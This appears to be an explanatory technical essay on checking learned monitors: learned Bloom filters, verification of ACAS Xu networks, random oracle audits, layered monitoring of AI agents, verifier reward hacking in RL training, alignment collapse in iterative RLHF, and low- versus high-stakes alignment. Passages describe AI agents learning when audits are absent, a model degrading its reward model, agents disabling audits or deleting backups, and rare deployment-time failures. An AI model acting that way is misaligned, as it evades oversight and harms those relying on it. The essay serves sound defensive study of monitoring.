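In 2018, Kraska and colleagues proposed saving memory with a learned model that recognizes many of the keys. Mitzenmacher defines this design precisely in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018). The system reports an item as present if the model's score for it reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it checks a backup Bloom filter, which contains every key that the model scores below the threshold. The system therefore never reports a key as absent, however bad the model is.

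For example, the invented service could store the titles of 100 million real articles and flag any answer that cites a title not on the list. An ordinary Bloom filter with an error rate of 1% would take up about 120 MB. Now suppose a model recognizes half the titles and wrongly accepts 0.5% of absent ones. If the model wrongly accepts a share α of absent titles and the backup filter a share β, the combined error rate is

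α + (1 − α)β

The backup filter needs an error rate of about 0.5% to keep the total error rate at 1%. It holds only 50 million titles and takes up about 69 MB, so the learned version saves memory if the model is smaller than 51 MB. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) also describes a version that adds a filter in front of the model to remove many absent items first.

A learned filter's error rate for absent titles depends on which titles people look up. An ordinary filter spreads all titles over its bits in the same seemingly random way, so its 1% error rate holds for any absent titles, as long as nobody picks them to exploit the formulas. Developers choose a learned filter's threshold and backup size using a sample of absent items, as *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection* (2025) explains. Titles invented by a language model may look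 much more like real ones than the titles in that sample do.

If the learned filter's model accepts 20% of the invented titles instead of 0.5%, the combined error rate rises to about 20.4%. If each of the service's 20,000 bad answers contained one invented title, the ordinary filter would miss 200 of them a day and the learned one about 4,100. Neither would ever flag a title on the list, but for this service that guarantee matters less than a low rate of missed inventions, which the learned filter no longer provides.

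The service can fix this by looking up a title in the full list whenever the filter reports it as present. The filter is always right when it reports a title as absent, so those titles need no lookup. If the model wrongly accepts more titles, the service does more lookups but makes no additional errors.

Even the promise about keys holds only if developers finalize the model and the list before they build the backup filter. If they later retrain the model but keep the old backup, the new model may reject listed titles that the backup doesn't contain. People may also search for items that the model wrongly accepts. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes learned filters designed to withstand such attacks.

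### Verifying the copy itself

Sometimes developers can prove that a learned copy is right, or find exactly where it is wrong. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its advice comes from tables that take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), 45 neural networks that approximate the tables together need only about 3 MB.

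Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that neural networks trained to replace a collision avoidance table did as well as the table in simulations. But simulations cover only a sample of situations, and one wrong turn could cause a collision.

Reluplex, a 2017 program, can prove that a neural network has a certain property for every input in a given range, such as never advising a turn toward a nearby aircraft. Each unit in the network outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the units that output zero are specified, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyze. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, so Reluplex rules out as many as it can without examining them individually. It either proves the property or finds an input that violates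 it, unless it runs out of time.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. The computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Properties like these concern the advice in a single situation, but a collision results from a sequence of advice and movement. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzed entire encounters and found that the compressed early prototype could fail to prevent a collision, even with perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had earlier used a similar analysis to prove two simplified systems safe.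 The results don't conflict, because they concern different systems and a proof covers only the system and property analyzed.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues treated the original table as the specification and tried to prove that the networks agree with it. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. A fast program checked each box first, and slower programs, including Reluplex, checked the boxes it could not settle. The system keeps the original table's entries for every box where the proof failed and uses the network only in the others.

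The system therefore uses the table's advice wherever the network might be wrong. A worse network would require a larger stored table, but the system's advice would not get worse. The guarantee holds only under the researchers' assumptions, including constant speeds for both aircraft.

Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems based on ACAS X, one horizontal and one vertical. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. They trained and tested on the same points, which would normally be a serious mistake. Here it is reasonable, because the networks only have to memorize a finite table. These were the results:

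| System | Points in the table | Share the networks got right | Size of networks | Size of stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every point. It rounds situations between points to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the situations between points.

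The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table belongs to a much larger system. A plain list of the best advice, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Each list is smaller than the corresponding networks with their corrections. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but they have not built either system at full scale.

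These methods don't work for monitors that read text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all. Solvers like Reluplex already have difficulty verifying networks far smaller than even a 400-million-parameter classifier. A linear probe is simple enough to analyze by itself, but its input comes from a language model, so a proof about how the probe treats every possible text would have to cover that model as well.

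Developers also have nothing to verify such a monitor against, because no formula defines which texts contain a fabricated reference, whereas the collision tables state the correct advice for each point. A service could store the oracle's verdicts and reuse them when the same texts come up again. Its verdicts on those texts would be as reliable as the oracle's, but it would have no guarantee for any others.

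### When developers can use an exact check

Developers have to state a property formally before an exact check can have the last word on it. This can be difficult even in mathematics. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Until someone does, it isn't certain that Axiom proved the intended theorem.

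Developers can often state only a narrower property than the one they want. The invented service, for example, could require every cited title to be in a particular database and remove any reference that fails the lookup. The language model would then affect only how many references get through. The service would also remove references to real articles that are missing from the database.

The check also has to be practical to run in every case the guarantee covers. Once a proof is in Lean, checking it often takes little compute. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. But Xena's author couldn't compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on their own computer and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura warns that the current way of running independent checkers doesn't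 scale to the libraries of over a billion lines some people are proposing.

If checking everything costs too much, developers can limit the guarantee to the cases that matter most. Suppose 1% of the invented service's answers go to law firms. Sending these 10,000 answers to the oracle would cost $1,000 a day. The service can reliably identify them from the customer's account. If it instead used a learned classifier to find legal questions, any the classifier missed would go unchecked.

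The system also needs a safe default for cases that the exact check can't settle in time. A proof checker's default is to withhold acceptance. When Sutherland ran older versions of con-leche and con-ron on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they declined it because they did not support one of its definitions. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after he raised the limit. Both problems caused delays but could not have led anyone to accept a false proof.

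A collision-avoidance system can't wait like this, because it has to give new advice about once a second, and giving none may be the most dangerous option. Damour and colleagues therefore had to keep a correct answer ready for every situation where they could not prove that the network was right.

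## Random oracle checks during training and operation

Besides escalating answers, a service can run *random audits*, in which it sends randomly chosen answers to the oracle regardless of the monitor's score.

Suppose the invented service spends $5,000 a day escalating the 50,000 highest-scoring answers, which include 17,000 of the 20,000 bad ones. It delivers the other 950,000, including the remaining 3,000 bad ones. For another $100 a day, it audits 1,000 of these delivered answers at random, so each has a 1 in 950 chance of an audit.

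Escalating 1,000 more answers would catch more bad ones than the random audits do for the same money. If 2% of the answers just below the cutoff are bad, the service would catch about 20 of them, while the audits find about three. But escalation misses bad answers that the monitor confidently accepts. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 bad answers cite invented articles by real authors and get the monitor's lowest scores. Escalation would find them only if it covered nearly all traffic. The audits find about one a day because they select answers regardless of the monitor's score. They also avoid the problem in Rajput and colleagues' cascade, where a judge rechecked answers it had already accepted and measured an error rate far below the true one.

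The service should choose which answers to audit after the model has written them. If it always audited the first answer of each minute, people or AI agents could learn when nobody was checking.

Audits can't find errors that the oracle also accepts, and people still have to recheck the errors it reports. If the oracle wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, the 1,000 daily audits will produce about ten wrong rejections along with the three real errors.

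### Auditing some groups more heavily

A service may want to audit some answers more often than others, such as those with middling scores. It can still estimate the total number of bad answers without bias if it knows each answer's audit probability ρ and none of these is zero:

estimated number of bad answers = sum of 1/ρ over the audited answers that the oracle rejects

A bad answer adds 1/ρ to the sum with probability ρ, so on average it adds 1. An escalated answer has ρ = 1, so it counts once.

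For example, suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 bad answers are among the 50,000 just below the escalation cutoff, and the other 2,000 are among the remaining 900,000. The service audits 500 answers from each group:

| Group | Audit probability | Weight | Bad answers found, on average | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 answers just below the cutoff | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 900,000 other answers | 1 in 1,800 | 1,800 | 1.1 | 2,000 |

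The weights give the correct total of 3,000 bad answers. Without them, the service would find that 1.1% of the audited answers were bad and estimate a total of about 10,600.

Auditing the smaller group so heavily finds 11 bad answers a day instead of three, but it makes the estimate of the total slightly less precise. The standard error is about 1,900, compared with 1,700 when every answer is equally likely to be audited, because each bad answer found in the large group now adds 1,800 to the estimate. The most precise estimate would come from using only about 140 of the 1,000 audits on the smaller group. The best split therefore depends on whether the audits are mainly meant to find examples of errors or to count errors accurately.

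Either way, one day's audits give only a rough count. Thirty days of equal-probability audits cost $3,000 and reduce the standard error of the average daily count to about 310. Also using the monitor's scores, as in prediction-powered inference, can reduce it further if the scores still help predict which of these answers are bad.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a particular fault, such as inventing court cases in one area of law, occurs k times a day among the 950,000 unescalated answers. The audits sample an example of it k/950 times a day on average, so the average wait for the first example is 950/k days. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about three times as long.

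| Times the fault occurs per day | Average wait until an audit finds it | Wait for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 days | 7.8 years |
| 10 | 95 days | 285 days |
| 100 | 9.5 days | 28 days |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 23 hours |

For the fault that occurs 3,000 times a day, audits find about three occurrences daily. In every row, though, the fault occurs about 950 times on average before an audit finds it. A rare fault takes longer to find, but it also does harm more slowly.

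The audits already find about 22 bad answers a week, so finding an example of a new fault doesn't always reveal the fault. If the new bad answers look like the old ones, the only sign is a higher weekly count. A doubling to 44 would be hard to miss, but a 10% rise, or 300 more bad answers a day, would bring the count to about 24, which is well within normal variation.

The best number of audits depends on how much harm each bad answer does. At $20 each, a fault costs about $19,000 before an audit finds it. Suppose a new fault appears every month and the service fixes it as soon as an audit finds an example. With n audits a day, the yearly costs are

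- undetected faults: 12 × $20 × 950,000/n
- audits: $0.10 × 365 × n

The total is lowest at about 2,500 audits a day, where each part costs about $91,000 a year.

The best number of audits grows with the square root of the harm, so a fault that does four times as much damage justifies twice as many. But if each bad answer did $1 million of damage, the best number would be about 560,000 a day, and the total cost would be $41 million a year. Sending all 950,000 answers a day to the oracle before delivery would cost $35 million a year, and an accurate oracle would stop all of these faults.

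Random audits therefore suit faults that recur, do limited harm each time and can be fixed. They are a poor defense against an error that must not happen even once, because they usually miss it, and when they do catch it, the damage may already be done.

For common faults, repair time matters more than the number of audits. If the service takes a week to fix the fault that occurs 3,000 times a day, users receive another 21,000 bad answers after the audits find it, unless the service sends every answer of that kind to the oracle in the meantime.

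### Random checks in a layered system

Some systems have several monitors, each more capable and expensive than the one before. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that looks for unauthorized behavior by AI agents in the company's internal traffic. Layer 0 consists of probes on the models' activations, layer 1 is a model that reviews activity, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI evaluates the monitors by auditing current internal traffic and by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

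In such a system, developers can also send the more capable monitors a random share of the activity that the probes didn't flag, so that these monitors catch some of the bad actions the probes missed. Suppose the probes miss 30% of bad actions, and layer 1 receives a random 1% of the unflagged activity and recognizes 90% of the bad actions in that sample. The share of bad actions that go unnoticed because the probes missed them falls only from 30% to 29.7%. But developers now see about one in 110 of the probes' misses, which they can use to estimate the miss rate and retrain the probes.

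Layer 1 can wrongly clear actions too, so it needs random checks. If the probes and layer 1 each send a random 1% of the actions they clear to the next layer, an action that both clear has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching layer 2. Each bad action found this way represents about 10,000 others.

### What audits add during training

Moya and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which a fixed verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are accepting wrong answers. If p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward does not penalize increases in q. For example, if p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls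 from 42% to 35%.

They also worked out when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which training would have to change the model's weights to make correct answers, misses and rejected answers more likely. (Each is the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability.) Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The left-hand term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor misses over correct answers. If it is negative, it slows or reverses the growth of q. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with q, so misses that are already common tend to become more common. In simulations of simple one-step decisions, a model that started with q at 10% gave more correct answers as training went on. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when q started at 50%, it fell throughout.

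Developers can't rely on the records of the training run to notice this. Suppose two cases have the same requests, verifier, starting model and training method, but every answer the verifier accepts is right in the first case and some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, and training uses no other information about correctness, so the answers, rewards, gradients and weights have exactly the same probabilities in both. Any alarm based on these records therefore goes off as often when the verifier accepts no wrong answers as when it accepts some.

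Developers who know that some accepted answers are wrong still can't tell which ones. For any accepted answer, the records could be the same whether it is right or wrong, so any method of labeling it will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

The records also aren't enough to guarantee that a correction will reduce misses without reducing correct answers. If the correct answers and the misses were swapped, the records would be the same, but a correction that had reduced misses would now reduce correct answers. The same is true of penalties that keep the model close to its starting point, because they depend only on the model and the verifier.

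These results rule out guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong. Developers who know the subject can still recognize errors by reading the answers, but they are then relying on information the verifier did not supply.

Audits supply such information, since each audited label rules out every possibility that contradicts it. The simplest way to use these labels is to change the weights to make the wrong answers found in audits less likely. This may also make correct answers less likely, because they depend on the same weights. In one simulation, the correction at first made both less likely.

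The researchers therefore remove part of the correction. Let g be the direction in which the verifier's reward pushes the weights, and let ∇p_A be the direction that makes the audited misses more likely. The correction is

u = −λ(∇p_A − the part of ∇p_A that lies along g)

where λ sets its strength. What remains is at right angles to g, so for a very small step it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a miss, whatever probability the correction takes from misses goes to correct answers.

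The proof that this works depends on several assumptions besides a verifier that accepts all correct answers. Training must follow exact gradients in infinitely small steps. The audits must cover every miss the model could give during training, and the correction must outweigh the reward's push toward misses. With a further assumption that the correction never becomes too weak, q has a limit at every time t:

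q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is the strongest push toward misses, and κ measures the correction's effectiveness at its weakest. The effect of the starting value q(0) fades, and the limit settles at D/(4λκ), which is lower when the correction is stronger.

Full coverage is unrealistic because a language model can write too many different wrong answers to audit them all. Partial coverage can be enough if reducing the audited misses also reduces the others. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even as misses become rarer.

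To test the method under more ordinary conditions, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the verifier would accept a copy of the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

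After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to the test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and applied their correction, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of accepted answers lowered this to 95.2%.

This test made auditing easy. Nearly a third of the initial training examples contained the same mistake, so a few audits were enough to find it. The audit labels were also always right, and the audit rate of one quarter was about 240 times the invented service's rate. A rare mistake that takes many forms would probably be much harder to remove.

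Developers could also use the weights from the previous estimates to correct the reward itself. If they audit a share ρ of accepted answers, they can give each audited miss a reward of 1 − 1/ρ and leave other rewards unchanged. With ρ at a quarter, an audited miss gets −3 and an unaudited one gets 1, so a miss earns 0 on average, as it would if the oracle checked everything. At the invented service's audit rate, about one in every 950 misses would be audited and get a reward of −949. The average would still be right, but such rare and extreme rewards would probably make training unstable.

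### Relabeling the current system's outputs

Audits during operation also provide training data that matches what the system does now. Robotics researchers had a similar problem with mismatched training data in controllers that learn from an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how the problem arises and gives an algorithm for it, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

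Suppose a controller learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, which mostly show the car in the middle of the road. If a mistake takes the car to the edge, the controller faces a situation that the recordings don't cover, and it may make further mistakes, possibly on all the remaining steps. If the controller errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the driver encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the driver's by as much as T²ε, where the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

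DAgger collects labels in the situations that the controller itself gets into:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a controller on the recordings.
2. Let the controller do the task, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier ones, and train a new controller on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the controller that does best in validation.

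In early rounds, the expert can also take control some of the time, so that a poor controller doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, at least one of the controllers satisfies

cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

ε_N is the lowest average error that any single controller of the chosen type could achieve on the situations from all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a task with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 10. If the expert can recover quickly, so that u is 1, uTε_N is 0.1 for the same error rate. The constant may be larger than 0.1, but it doesn't grow with T. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in one video game and playing Super Mario Bros.

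The bound is much weaker when mistakes are irreversible. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, even an expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T²ε_N.

When a monitor supplies the reward for training, the model moves toward answers the monitor overrates, much as the controller's mistakes take the car toward the edge. The remedy is also similar. Developers can label a random sample of the current model's answers, add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the monitor. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment with a program-writing model, refitting the monitor during training prevented most of the damage.

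The theorem doesn't apply unchanged to such a monitor, because it requires a loss function with a single lowest point (strong convexity), which neural networks generally lack. If no monitor of the chosen type can tell convincing fabrications from real references, ε_N also stays high no matter how many rounds developers run.

Developers can use the same random audits for measurement and training if they measure first. They compare the oracle's verdicts with those of the monitor that was in use when the model wrote the answers, record the monitor's error rate, and only then add the answers to the training data.

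### When retraining a reward model makes it worse

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. In the iterated version, they regularly collect new preferences on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model to correct its scores for answers it has started to overrate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this process can instead reinforce the reward model's errors.

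They treat the process as a game in which the language model moves first. Its answers determine the data for the next reward model, which then fits those data as well as it can. A language model trained to do well in the whole game would have to account for how each answer changes the next reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead treats the current reward model as fixed.

The researchers derive the reward that the language model should receive if training took this effect into account. For a reward model that learns by minimizing squared error, it works out to

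r − (r − U)k

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and U is the answer's true quality. The factor k measures how much retraining on this answer would carry over to the scores of the model's other answers. If r is 0.9, U is 0.2 and k is 0.5, the answer should get 0.55 instead of 0.9. When k is positive, overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

Without this correction, training can end in what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The language model gives more and more answers that the reward model overrates, and these become the data for the next reward model. Accurate labels on those answers may not prevent collapse if the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. Such a model can't fit every answer well, so fitting the current answers better can mean scoring others worse. In experiments with small neural networks, collapse was particularly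 likely when the reward model had this limitation.

Their method, foresighted policy optimization, adds a cheap approximation of the missing term to training. The method prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Its theory assumes that the reward model has a single best setting and nearly reaches it before each update of the language model. But where k is negative, the missing term gives extra reward to overrated answers, so a language model could in principle gain by making its next reward model less accurate.

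In this theory, each new reward model learns only from the current language model's answers. DAgger keeps all the earlier labels, so a reward model should be less likely to lose what it had learned about other answers. Keeping the labels doesn't help if the reward model is too simple to fit them all.

### The low-stakes argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates low-stakes situations from high-stakes ones. In the low-stakes setting described in *low vs high stakes alignment*, developers keep training and deploying a model, and each new version can learn from everything that happened up to, say, one to three months earlier. Any single action can also do only limited harm, measured by comparing what happens if the model takes a bad action and then behaves well with what happens if it behaves well throughout.

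Frequent random checks and retraining can then limit the total loss. Suppose each occurrence of a fault costs at most h, the audit probability is ρ, the fault occurs k times a day, and retraining removes it d days after the first audit finds it. The average loss from that fault is at most about

h × (1/ρ + k × d)

For the invented service, h is $20, 1/ρ is 950 and d might be 30. A fault that occurs 10 times a day would cost about $25,000 in total. One that occurs 3,000 times a day would cost about $1.8 million, nearly all of it incurred while the service waits for the retrained model.

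These amounts may be acceptable. The model doesn't have to be right about every input in advance, but it has to learn from its mistakes, and retraining must not keep adding faults as fast as it removes them. The oracle must also be able to recognize the faults.

The argument fails when a single action can do damage that no later training can undo. An AI agent might delete a company's only backup or publish a secret. One with enough access could switch off the audits. In these cases, u in DAgger's analysis is very large.

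*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that performs well on its training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some input after deployment. If that input comes up once a year, the invented service's audits have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and they would do so only after the model has acted. Retraining on ordinary answers may not change the model's behavior on that input, because those answers contain no example of the failure.

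More audits help very little with such rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million unescalated answers is catastrophic, the service would need about 3 million audits that find no catastrophic answers. Those audits would cost $300,000 and take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. A rate just below that limit would still allow almost one catastrophic answer every day.
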